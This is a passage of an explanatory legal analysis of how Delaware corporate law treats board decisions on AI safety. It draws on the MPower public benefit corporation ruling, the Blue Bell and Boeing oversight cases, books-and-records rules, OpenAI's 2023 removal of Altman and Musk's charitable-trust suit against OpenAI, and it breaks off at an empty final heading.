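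Lawyers can argue this question either way. The danger that directors will favour a friendly buyer is just as great in a PBC, and may be greater because a vague public purpose gives them another way to explain a low price. On the other hand, the legislature wrote a lenient test into section 365(b), and a stricter test from case law could defeat the legislature's purpose. Cook also cites a compromise that Frederick Alexander and colleagues discussed in 2014. A court might require directors to seek the greatest total value for stockholders and public beneficiaries together, but defer to them on how to divide it. In the example above, a judge could ask whether MPower's board had searched hard enough for a good combination of price and student lending, but would not question its decision to give up $6 million for the sake of the lending.

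### How the safe harbor decided the case

The directors asked Cook to dismiss the suit before either side had gathered evidence. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether they could support a claim. Cook put the burden on the stockholders and did not require the directors to show that they had balanced anything. To avoid the safe harbor, the stockholders had to allege facts from which a judge could reasonably infer that the directors had failed to meet one of its conditions.

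The stockholders conceded that all three committee members were disinterested and independent. In doing so, they gave up what might have been their best argument, that Tilden Park had influenced both sides of the deal. Tilden Park's two directors had stayed out of the January vote, and neither sat on the committee.

Section 365(b) does not define "informed," so Cook gave the word its ordinary meaning. He started from the general rule that directors must gather all the material information reasonably available before they decide. How far they must fall short of that rule to lose a lawsuit depends on the standard of review. Under the business judgment rule, a plaintiff must show gross negligence, which in Delaware company law is close to recklessness. Under enhanced scrutiny, a plaintiff need only show that the directors' efforts to inform themselves fell outside the range of reasonableness.

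Cook did not decide which test applies when a PBC changes hands, because he thought the stockholders failed both. They admitted at the hearing that they had no facts to show gross negligence. They complained that the committee's adviser should have searched the market more thoroughly, but Cook held that this concerned only their financial interests. He reasoned that PBC directors must inform themselves about three interests, so a plaintiff who says they failed to do so must address all three. The stockholders had alleged nothing about what the committee knew, or should have found out, about students or the company's mission.

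Lawyers disagree about what this requires of a plaintiff. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) reads Cook as suggesting that a plaintiff must show an unreasonable failure on all three interests. Taken literally, that would leave the requirement to balance with very little meaning. If an AI company's board studied profit forecasts for a month and then released a model without looking at any safety tests, a stockholder who sued would lose, because the board had informed itself very well about one of the three interests. Simmerman and colleagues describe the plaintiffs' mistake more loosely, as a failure to challenge the whole of the committee's balancing obligations. A later judge could adopt that reading and still agree that the MPower suit had to fail.

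In their brief opposing the motion to dismiss, the stockholders argued for the first time that the committee had not balanced anything, and they relied on the absence of any record of balancing. Cook refused to treat the argument as part of the complaint, because a plaintiff cannot amend a complaint through a brief. He also called it conclusory, meaning that it lacked supporting facts. He had little sympathy for their lack of evidence, because they could have made a books-and-records demand before suing and had chosen not to.

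The last condition was that the decision not be one that every sensible person would reject, which Cook treated as a question of waste. MPower had given up control at a steep discount, but it had received money it urgently needed. The stockholders did not claim waste in their complaint and did not answer the directors' arguments about it.

With the safe harbor intact, the law deemed the committee to have satisfied its fiduciary duties, and Cook dismissed the claim against it.

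### Bad faith and section 144

The directors had also relied on section 144, as amended in March 2025, which protects many conflicted transactions that disinterested directors approve in good faith, and on the clause in MPower's charter that limited directors' liability. Cook wrote that he did not need to decide either defence but would "almost certainly" have dismissed the claim on both. Such remarks, called dicta, indicate how a judge is thinking but do not bind later courts.

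Section 144 requires the approving directors to know the material facts. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025) defines a disinterested director as one who is not a party to the deal, has no material interest in it, and has no material relationship with anyone who does. If most of the board fails this test, a committee of at least two directors who pass it must approve or recommend the deal. Being nominated by an interested investor does not disqualify a director. In a listed company, the law presumes a director is disinterested if the board has found that the director meets the stock exchange's independence rules. A plaintiff needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome that presumption.

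The MPower stockholders accepted that they could overcome section 144 only by showing that the committee had acted in bad faith. They also had to show bad faith to avoid the charter clause, which did not cover it. Cook thought a plaintiff could conceivably do so by alleging that PBC directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance the three interests. But section 365(c) normally prevents damages on that basis unless there is a conflict of interest.

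Section 365(c) does not specify whose conflicts matter. The MPower committee that made the decision had none, but if the whole board counts, a plaintiff might point to conflicts among directors who did not vote. Cook did not decide the question because the defendants had not relied on section 365(c). It could matter at an AI company if one director has ties to a competitor and the others vote to delay a product. The board's safest course would be to give the decision to a committee that excludes that director, though that might not be enough.

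The claim against the two funds also failed, because there was no breach of duty for them to have aided. Section 365(b) treats directors who meet its conditions as having fulfilled their duties. Section 144 and charter clauses, by contrast, prevent a court from granting certain remedies against certain people. Directors protected in these ways may still have breached their duties, so someone who helped them can still be liable. The 2025 amendment expressly preserves such claims.

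This part of the ruling could also protect outsiders in a dispute over safety. If a large investor urged an AI company's board to hold back a model, and the safe harbor covered the directors' decision, a claim that the investor aided a breach would fail along with the claim against the directors. But Gibson Dunn points out that section 365(b) does not settle claims that controlling stockholders breached their own duties. Cook also did not consider whether the two funds together controlled MPower. Under the 2025 definition, the right to choose most of the board makes an investor a controlling stockholder, but the funds gained that right only through the disputed deal.

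### What the ruling did not test

The result depended largely on what the stockholders had conceded and what they had left out. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) says that MPower won because nobody had properly alleged a failure to balance, and that the record did not show that the committee had balanced the three interests. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) gives more credit to the committee's independence, its own advisers and its search for other offers. The two explanations are compatible, because a careful process leaves a plaintiff with less to allege. But Cooley's point matters more to anyone who hopes to rely on a stated purpose in court.

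The committee never had to argue that it had accepted a worse price to help students. It probably could have made a decent case, since a lender that breaches its debt covenants may soon be unable to lend to anyone. The stockholders attacked only the search for a better deal, so Cook had no reason to ask whether the mission had influenced the decision or whether the deal served it. The ruling confirms that PBC directors may pursue something other than the highest price, but it gives very little guidance on how a judge would treat directors who say that an expensive decision served the charter's purpose when a stockholder has evidence of another motive.

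The decision also comes from a trial court, and the Delaware Supreme Court could disagree with it. Gibson Dunn warned two days after the ruling that an appeal was possible. Sidley mentioned no appeal in September, and none had been reported by early December 2026. The law firms that have written about the case advise companies and their boards, so they have some reason to emphasise how well the safe harbor works. Even so, Gibson Dunn cautions against reading too much into the decision and says a differently written complaint could be materially harder to defeat.

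### Applying the ruling to a delayed AI model

No court has applied this reasoning to a safety decision, so applying it to an AI company is an inference. In the earlier example, a company holds back a model because it could help someone attack a power grid. A stockholder with a large enough stake to sue might then ask the court to hold the directors liable.

A complaint that described only the lost sales would have the same flaw as the one against MPower. It would address the stockholders' financial interests but not the people an attack could harm or the charter's purpose. The stockholder would need different kinds of facts to get past the safe harbor.

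| What the stockholder must show | Facts that might support it | Facts that would probably not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The directors had a conflict of interest | Directors who voted for the delay own a large stake in a competitor that gains from it | The directors own stock in the company, or a large investor nominated them |
| The directors were uninformed | They voted without seeing the test results, asking what the delay would cost or considering who might benefit from the model | Their estimate of the lost sales turned out to be too low |
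| The decision was waste | They gave up the model for nothing, knowing that engineers had already removed the danger | A competitor released a similar model without an accident |
| The directors did not balance at all | Messages show that they chose the delay for another reason and settled on safety as the explanation afterwards | The minutes do not say how much weight they gave each interest |

The last row is the least certain, because the safe harbor does not specify what happens if directors never tried to balance. A stockholder with good evidence of pretext could build on Cook's remark about bad faith, although section 365(c) might still bar damages against directors who had no conflict of interest.

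Directors deciding when to release a product should be in a stronger position than MPower's committee, because such a decision does not normally call for enhanced scrutiny. Cook quotes an earlier 2026 Chancery ruling that situations calling for enhanced scrutiny have two features: the circumstances can subtly undermine the judgment of even independent directors, and the directors are intruding on stockholders' own rights. A change of control can have both. The MPower deal also moved most of the ownership from one group of stockholders to another and handed over the power to choose the board.

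A decision to delay a model usually has neither feature. Under section 141(a), in Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board decides when to release a model, so a delay does not normally intrude on stockholders' rights. All stockholders, including any directors who own stock, bear the cost of the delay in proportion to their shares. A delay is also easier to reverse. If new tests show the model is safe, the board can release it the following week, whereas MPower's other stockholders could not simply take back control once the funds had it.

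For these reasons, a court would probably apply the business judgment rule in deciding whether the directors were informed. Cook was uncertain about the right test because of the change of control, and there is little reason to use the stricter version when control doesn't change. The stockholder would then have to allege something close to recklessness, such as a vote to shelve the company's main product after a ten-minute discussion with no documents. It would be very hard to attack a board on this ground if it had read a summary of the tests, questioned the people who ran them and seen an estimate of the cost, even if it had misjudged the risk.

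Some delays would deserve closer review. If a hostile bidder had offered to buy the company and the board then withheld its best model to make the company less attractive, a court could treat the delay as a takeover defence and apply enhanced scrutiny. A conflict of interest would arise if a controlling stockholder also owned a competing AI company. Section 144 now covers any "act or transaction" that gives a controlling stockholder a benefit the other stockholders do not share, and that might include a decision to keep a product off the market. The directors would then be wise to give the decision to a disinterested committee with the power to refuse what the controlling stockholder wanted.

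## Blue Bell and Boeing: what courts infer when safety is missing from board records

A stockholder who thinks a board did too little about safety has a different claim from one who objects to an expensive delay. The safety claim rests on the duty of oversight, which lawyers call *Caremark* after a 1996 ruling of the Court of Chancery. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's most serious risks to the board, especially the risk of breaking the law. They must then pay attention to those reports.

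Directors can breach the duty by never trying to set up a reporting system or by consciously ignoring a warning. Either way, the stockholder has to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough. Bad faith is a form of disloyalty, so the usual charter clause limiting directors' liability does not cover it.

William Allen, who decided *Caremark*, called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. The suit is normally derivative, so the stockholder must allege specific facts showing that the board cannot decide fairly whether to sue because too many directors have a conflict of interest or face a substantial likelihood of liability. The stockholder needs those facts before the court allows any general exchange of evidence, and the company's own records are usually the best place to find them.

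### Contaminated ice cream at Blue Bell

Blue Bell Creameries, based in Texas, sold almost nothing but ice cream. In early 2015 its products spread listeria bacteria, and three people died. The company recalled everything it had made, closed its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. It then ran so short of cash that it gave an outside investor the right to acquire 42 percent of the company.

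Jack Marchand, a Blue Bell stockholder, demanded the board's records before he sued. Inspectors had reported problems such as dripping condensation since 2009, and tests had found listeria five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. The board minutes for those years contained no discussion of listeria. The only reference to sanitation in the 2014 minutes was an executive's remark in September that an outside audit "went well". The board met on 19 February 2015, six days after Texas health officials told the company about positive tests, and again did not discuss listeria.

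The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit. Blue Bell had sanitation manuals and outside audits, and its managers regularly briefed the board on operations, so the judge thought Marchand was complaining that an existing system had worked badly. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019). Strine reasoned that the manuals and audits showed only that managers were following some of the rules. Managers at any company will mention operations at a board meeting, and if that were enough, the duty of oversight would mean nothing. The directors had to try to create a board-level system for monitoring food safety, because it was "essential and mission critical" to a company that sold one product.

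The ruling did not require the system to work well. Strine listed earlier suits that had failed because the board had a relevant committee or received regular reports, including one against a bank that had paid $50 million in fines.

Marchand's case continued for years, and his estate took it over when he died. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Set to Face Persistent Outbreak Claims in Delaware* (2025) reports that a $60 million settlement of a related lawsuit in 2020 did not end the case. Nathan Cook, who later decided the MPower case, held a trial that finished in late March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026) reports that the former chief executive testified that the board met monthly and kept detailed minutes. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable because bad faith is hard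 to prove. Gaps in the minutes had been enough to get the case to trial, but the plaintiff still had to prove what the directors knew.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS relied on a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. By 2020 Boeing had estimated its costs at $20 billion, plus more than $2.5 billion related to litigation.

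Pension funds that owned Boeing stock made a books-and-records demand and received more than 44,100 documents, totaling over 630,000 pages. Given the size of that collection, Zurn (2021) concluded in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* that if it contained nothing to support the directors on some point, she could reasonably infer at this early stage that no such evidence existed. She found gaps very similar to those at Blue Bell.

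| What the court looked for | Blue Bell | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| A board committee responsible for safety | None | None until April 2019. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks. |
| Regular board time for safety | No schedule for discussing it | None until after the second crash |
| Safety reports that managers had to deliver | None | None. The chief executive wrote to the board when he chose to. |
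| Warnings that stopped with managers | Positive listeria tests | Employees' complaints and an internal analysis of what MCAS could do |

The records from the months between the crashes were especially damaging. The board held its first call about the October crash 25 days after it happened. Attendance was optional, and nobody kept minutes. At a two-day meeting in December, the directors set aside five minutes for a legal memorandum that covered the crash among other matters. In February they decided to delay any investigation, and the second plane crashed 13 days later. No minutes or agenda from November to March mentioned a discussion of grounding the aircraft. In late April the board finally spent about two and a quarter hours on the 737 MAX.

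The directors pointed to presentations that called safety an "enduring value" and to their interest in the Federal Aviation Administration's review of the plane. Zurn was unimpressed by what she called "safety taglines" and thought the board had followed the review mainly to find out when it could start selling planes. A company that often repeats its public purpose could face the same problem if its directors never ask for test results.

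Zurn also allowed the claim that the board had ignored a warning. Directors had seen press reports that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS from pilots, and they accepted the chief executive's assurance that the plane was safe. She relied partly on emails to show that the directors knew they were falling short. Five days after the second crash, the director Arthur Collins suggested spending a whole board meeting on quality and safety. He later recalled that he had begun every board meeting at another company with that subject. Using a sensible suggestion against the people who received it seems a little harsh, but Zurn also relied on false statements to newspapers about how quickly the board had responded, and she thought the gaps in the records would support the same conclusion without any emails.

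The court dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers and a claim about the roughly $38.6 million in stock awards that the chief executive kept when he left. The directors settled the remaining claims in November 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing.

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and Boeing stockholders sued again. By then the board had a safety committee of independent directors, and a new safety organisation reported to it, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026). Zurn dismissed this second suit in August 2026. As Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains, for directors to be liable for ignoring a warning, it must clearly signal illegality or imminent damage to the company, they must consciously ignore it, and it must closely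 relate to the harm that follows. Reports of serious, recurring problems did not by themselves show bad faith. The comparison with the first case is imperfect because the door plug caused no deaths, but the two cases suggest that directors are much safer legally when they have asked for bad news and discussed it than when none has reached them.

Under Delaware law, the business judgment rule therefore protects directors who hold back a product after a worrying test, but directors who deliberately ignore the test may breach their duty of loyalty and have to pay damages themselves. The duty of oversight gives directors a strong reason to find out what the test showed and to have the minutes record their discussion, although it does not require them to stop selling anything.

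### What stockholders can see since 2025

A stockholder makes a books-and-records demand under section 220 by sending the company a sworn request that describes the purpose and the records sought. If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, the stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order an inspection. The purpose must relate to the person's interest as a stockholder. Someone who merely disagrees with a decision will probably get no records, as the Disney investor found.

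Before 2025, judges increasingly let stockholders see emails and text messages as well as formal records. In March 2025, the legislature amended the Delaware Code to limit an ordinary inspection to a list of formal records. The most useful are minutes of board and committee meetings, materials the directors received in connection with their actions, and questionnaires about directors' independence.

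The amended section has two exceptions. If a company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce their "functional equivalent". For Boeing's first call after the crash, that might have been the talking points managers prepared. A stockholder can also ask for other specific records, such as emails, but must show a compelling need for them and prove by clear and convincing evidence that they are essential. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) raises the question of whether the compelling-need exception will leave the rule with little effect.

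Today Boeing's stockholders might not see Collins's email before suing, though they could get it through ordinary discovery if the case survived a motion to dismiss. They would still see the agendas and minutes, and could use them to show that the board had not discussed safety. Very thin minutes might be a bigger obstacle, because even a two-line entry for a meeting counts as minutes. The first exception then probably would not apply, and the stockholder would have to meet the much stricter test for emails.

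Full minutes can help a company get a suit dismissed. Before handing over records, a company can require that any later complaint on the subject incorporate all of those records, so the judge can read a damaging quotation in context. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) also predicts that the amendment will favour companies that document board work thoroughly.

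Missing records do not always count against directors. Marchand and the Boeing funds had asked to see board records before suing, so they could argue that a discussion missing from the files had probably never happened. The MPower stockholders could not argue this because they had not asked for records. A stockholder who suspects that a safety decision was a pretext would be wise to request them before suing. If the company says it delayed a model because of alarming tests, but the board papers from before the delay don't mention tests, the stockholder has some evidence that the company came up with the explanation later.

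### Oversight in a company whose purpose is safety

Strine and Zurn inferred that safety was central from each company's business and the rules governing it. A stockholder suing an AI company could make the same argument and also point to its charter. Directors who have told investors that the company exists to develop AI safely could hardly say that they considered safety minor. The charter would probably serve as extra evidence rather than create a new duty. No court is known to have decided whether a stated purpose can make a risk "mission critical". *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on any oversight claim about AI risk.

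Directors would have some good replies. Courts apply the duty of oversight mainly to compliance with the law and give boards more freedom over business risks, so a developer that had broken no rule might say that it had only misjudged its product. *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims* (Sultanian, 2026) explains that in a 2026 case about the financial company B. Riley, the Court of Chancery also said that oversight concerns a company's internal compliance, not misconduct by outsiders. If an attacker used an AI model to shut down a power grid, the directors could point out that the attacker was an outsider. The stockholder could answer that the company's own tests and safeguards were internal, and would have a much better case if the company had ignored a legal requirement to have them.

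PBC directors without a conflict of interest might have another defence under section 365(c), which normally keeps a failure to balance profit and the public's interests from counting as bad faith. They could argue that a board that neglected safety had only balanced the two poorly.

That argument seems weak when the neglect has cost the company money. The duty of oversight protects the company from losses like Boeing's, and it is part of the ordinary company law that section 361 applies to PBCs. Suppose a developer's board never arranged to hear about dangerous test results, and the company later paid a huge fine for hiding them. A stockholder could sue over the fine without mentioning the balancing requirement, and might not need to meet the minimum shareholding in section 367. The safe harbor would give the directors little help, because it protects balancing decisions and this board never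 made one. If section 365(c) did cover such a case, directors of a company devoted to safe AI would have a weaker duty to oversee safety than directors of an ice cream company. A court would probably try to avoid that result, but the question is untested.

Directors could more easily defeat a complaint that they neglected the stated purpose if the company suffered no loss. Such a complaint would challenge how they balanced competing interests, and the company could recover little if an unsafe model hurt only outsiders and cost its developer nothing.

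### Suits over AI training and the rule against knowing illegality

Recent stockholder suits against technology companies over AI and data have mostly alleged lawbreaking rather than the release of dangerous models. An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers over Facebook users' privacy went to trial on 16 July 2025, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The parties settled the next day. In August 2026 an Apple stockholder alleged that the company's leaders had knowingly used copyrighted works to develop its AI, according to Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*.

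A similar suit against 13 directors and officers of Alphabet followed on 11 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026), the stockholder accuses them of adopting "an unlawful business strategy" of training AI on pirated datasets and people's voiceprints. The Apple and Alphabet suits are in federal court in California, and their claims remain allegations.

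Both suits draw on a rule stricter than the duty of oversight. Directors of a Delaware company may not knowingly cause it to break the law, even if they expect the violation to be profitable. In a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company where a mine explosion had killed 29 workers the year before, Strine wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." The business judgment rule does not protect a decision to break the law, and a charter cannot excuse directors from damages for a knowing violation.

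A public-benefit reason does not change this. A PBC can pursue its purpose only by lawful means. Section 365 lets directors choose among competing interests, but it does not let them commit crimes. An AI company's board could not hide an accident that the law required it to report, even if it feared a public panic. Nor could it approve training a model on books it knew were illegally copied, even if the model might help cure a disease.

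The rule applies only to directors who knowingly break the law. Directors who follow careful legal advice on an unsettled question are not disloyal if a court later disagrees. Delaware law also generally lets directors break a contract and pay damages, so a board could withhold a model it had promised to a customer if it decided that paying was better than delivering something dangerous. If a valid law or court order required the company to hand over the model, the board could challenge the requirement in court but could not use the charter to justify disobeying it.

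## OpenAI's removal of Sam Altman and the Musk trial: a mission argued over after the fact

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days. The directors owed their duties to a mission instead of to stockholders, the law gave them wide discretion, and they told outsiders very little about their reasons. The dismissal was not a safety decision in the strict sense, because the directors were not holding back a product. In 2026 a California jury heard three weeks of evidence on whether OpenAI had betrayed the same mission, but decided the case on another ground.

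### A nonprofit board in control of a company

Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its original purpose, according to the charter quoted in a court filing by OpenAI (2025), was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public. In April 2020 OpenAI changed this to ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

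The founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, but OpenAI received only about $133 million in donations between 2016 and 2020. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could sell investors a share of its future profits, up to a cap. According to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit, the nonprofit moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023.

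By 2023, six directors of a charity controlled one of the most valuable start-ups in the world. Investors had a claim on profits but could not vote for directors. OpenAI had told the public in 2019 that the subsidiary would put the mission ahead of investors' returns, and the directors had a fiduciary duty to the nonprofit's charitable purpose. Unlike directors of a public benefit corporation, they did not have to balance that purpose against profit. They could have stopped a product they thought dangerous even if every investor objected.

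### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November four of the six directors (Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner) removed Altman as chief executive and director, and Brockman as chair. In a public statement, they said they had concluded after a "deliberative review process" that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The statement gave no example of anything he had concealed or misstated, and no safety reason for the decision.

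*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the events that followed Altman's removal. Brockman resigned the same day. By his account, only one member of the management team, the technology chief Mira Murati, had known in advance. On 20 November Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research laboratory. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. The signatories accused the directors of undermining the mission and rejected the suggestion that OpenAI had been moving too fast for safety. Fortune (2023) reported that Sutskever later said he regretted his part in the removal.

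Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and served with two newcomers, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers.

### What the WilmerHale review found

Taylor and Summers then chose the law firm WilmerHale to review the removal and oversaw the review, according to OpenAI (2023). WilmerHale's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report itself.

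According to OpenAI's summary, the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman, although his conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary said that the November statement had given the directors' reasons accurately. It attributed the decision to a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work, its finances or what it had told investors, customers and partners. It also said that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to answer their concerns. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) reports that Taylor added, on a call with reporters, that the review had found the board acted in good faith.

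Toner's account connects the loss of trust to safety. In a May 2024 interview on the *TED AI Show*, she said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former directors also testified at the Musk trial that Altman had misled them. Murati, who was never a director, described Altman as deceptive with senior leaders in recorded testimony summarised in AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, but she had still wanted him to remain chief executive.

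The two accounts can both be true. The directors may have dismissed Altman because they could no longer believe what he told them, not because any particular product worried them. But a board oversees safety mainly through what managers report to it, so directors who cannot trust those reports have a safety problem even if every product is sound. Outsiders cannot tell how much this problem mattered to the directors in November 2023. The only official account of their reasons comes from the board that replaced them, which had by then decided to keep Altman, and Toner gave her fuller explanation six months after the dismissal.

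### What the silence cost

A board can usually dismiss a chief executive at any time without giving a reason, and OpenAI's directors may have had good grounds for saying little, such as the risk of a defamation suit. Neither WilmerHale nor any court found that they had broken the law. But their legal authority was of little use once the staff were ready to leave. Employees who had joined OpenAI because of its mission were given no facts connecting the dismissal to that mission, and nearly all of them sided with Altman. A short statement describing two or three times he had misinformed the board about safety would have given them evidence to consider, though it might not have changed their minds.

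The silence would also have hurt the directors in court. Suppose a PBC's board shelved a model, said only that it had lost confidence in the project, and explained six months later that managers had misreported the safety tests. A stockholder would call the later explanation a pretext. WilmerHale's criticisms of the process would also help the stockholder, because a board that skipped a full inquiry and never heard from the person it was judging is easier to call uninformed and could lose the section 365(b) safe harbor. The board would probably still win, but its case would be weaker.

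### Whether mission guardians defeat their own purpose

Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, think OpenAI's problem was its structure. In a 2026 paper they examine "mission guardians", people a for-profit business empowers to override its investors for the sake of a mission. According to Gioino, they argue that guardians can harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what the guardians want. They call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk".

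When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that chose its own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their pension funds' Unilever holdings, and Unilever's shares fell by more than a fifth over six months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories it controls, which the board had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

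Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors thought Altman could not be trusted to lead a safe company. He is still there, but the directors who cared most about safety have left, as have leading researchers who shared their concern. Fried concludes that the attempt to make OpenAI safer seems to have made it less safe.

He is comparing what happened with what the guardians had hoped for. It would be more useful, but much harder, to compare it with what would have happened at the same company without guardians. If investors had controlled OpenAI in 2023, directors worried about Altman's candour would probably have had no power to act, and the researchers might have left anyway. Unilever's share price reflected many things besides a dispute over ice cream. Guardians may also do most of their good without using their powers, if managers drop a risky plan because they expect a veto.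 Nobody would record that as a success, so a study of public conflicts will tend to find failures.

The two failures also had different causes. Fried told Gioino that the Ben & Jerry's directors "could do whatever they wanted", yet Unilever overrode them within about a year, so their legal powers were weaker than they looked. OpenAI's directors had all the legal power they needed, but they failed because their employees could quit and a rich company was waiting to hire them, which no charter can prevent.

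Fried's argument is strongest against sudden, drastic steps such as dismissing a popular founder. Delaying one model for stated reasons demands much less of employees and investors, so they are less likely to revolt. Fried thinks guardians can work if investors can remove them in an extreme case, because the guardians will then avoid going too far. Fan and Nguyen would rely less on each company's own design. They propose that corporate law require every AI start-up to have a board safety committee. Investors could then not avoid such oversight by backing a less cautious competitor, though a committee appointed by an investor-controlled board might seldom use its powers.

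### Musk's claim that OpenAI was a charitable trust

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. He sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June, and filed a new one with 26 claims in federal court on 5 August. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed many of the claims early, including those for breach of an express contract and breach of fiduciary duty. Musk withdrew his fraud claims days before the trial, which left breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (the allegation that the defendants had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense).

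A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a charitable purpose and intends to bind the recipient to it. Musk's theory was demanding because it treated OpenAI's nonprofit form as a condition of his gifts, not just a choice its directors had made and could revise. Musk had given about $38 million, more than a quarter of the donations OpenAI received through 2020. He said he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and its technology would be open source, meaning that anyone could use and modify it.

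OpenAI replied that Musk had no right to sue. An attorney general normally enforces a charity's purpose, but California's Supreme Court ruled in 1964 that people with a special interest in a trust may also do so. In 2005, a California court let a foundation sue a university for failing to appoint anyone qualified to a chair in heart and chest surgery that the foundation had endowed. Gonzalez Rogers held in January 2026 that a donor like Musk could sue in the same way, even though he had given through donor-advised funds, which take legal ownership of a gift and then pass it to a charity the donor recommends.

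OpenAI also argued that Musk's donations were general gifts. Under the legal treatise on which both sides relied, a gift to a charity for its general purposes does not create a trust, while a gift to a hospital for medical research does. OpenAI noted that its tax filings had reported no restricted donations. Gonzalez Rogers answered that a condition can be binding even if it matches what the charity already does, such as a condition that a research hospital use a gift for medical research. The parties disputed whether Musk had attached any conditions, and she left that question for trial. In March 2025, when she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring, she had called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

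### The founding papers and the private notes

Both sides could find support in the 2015 charter. Musk could rely on its promises that the technology would benefit the public and that OpenAI was not organised for anyone's private gain. But on open source, the charter said only that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Thephrase "when applicable" left the directors much freedom, and in 2020 OpenAI replaced "open source" with "distribute".

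The emails were more specific. By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for the computing power they needed and discussed forming a for-profit company. That September, Musk wrote that the others should either leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed themselves. Altman replied the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman gave similar assurances.

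Brockman's private notes were more damaging to OpenAI. In November 2017 he wrote that the founders could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is, loosely, a for-profit company with a social purpose.) He also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk and convert it without him. In 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

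OpenAI's lawyers used other messages to show that Musk had objected to losing control, not to profit. He had proposed attaching OpenAI to his company Tesla "as its cash cow". Altman and Brockman testified that he had demanded control of OpenAI and stopped funding it when they refused. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared the for-profit company to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. Molo also presented hours of testimony about Altman's 2023 removal to cast doubt on his integrity and commitment to the mission.

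The lawyers had to use old emails and what Musk called Brockman's diary, rather than an organised record, to reconstruct how OpenAI's leaders interpreted the mission. Brockman's notes would still have existed if OpenAI had kept formal minutes explaining why its leaders thought a for-profit subsidiary served the mission, but the company could have answered them better.

### A verdict about timing

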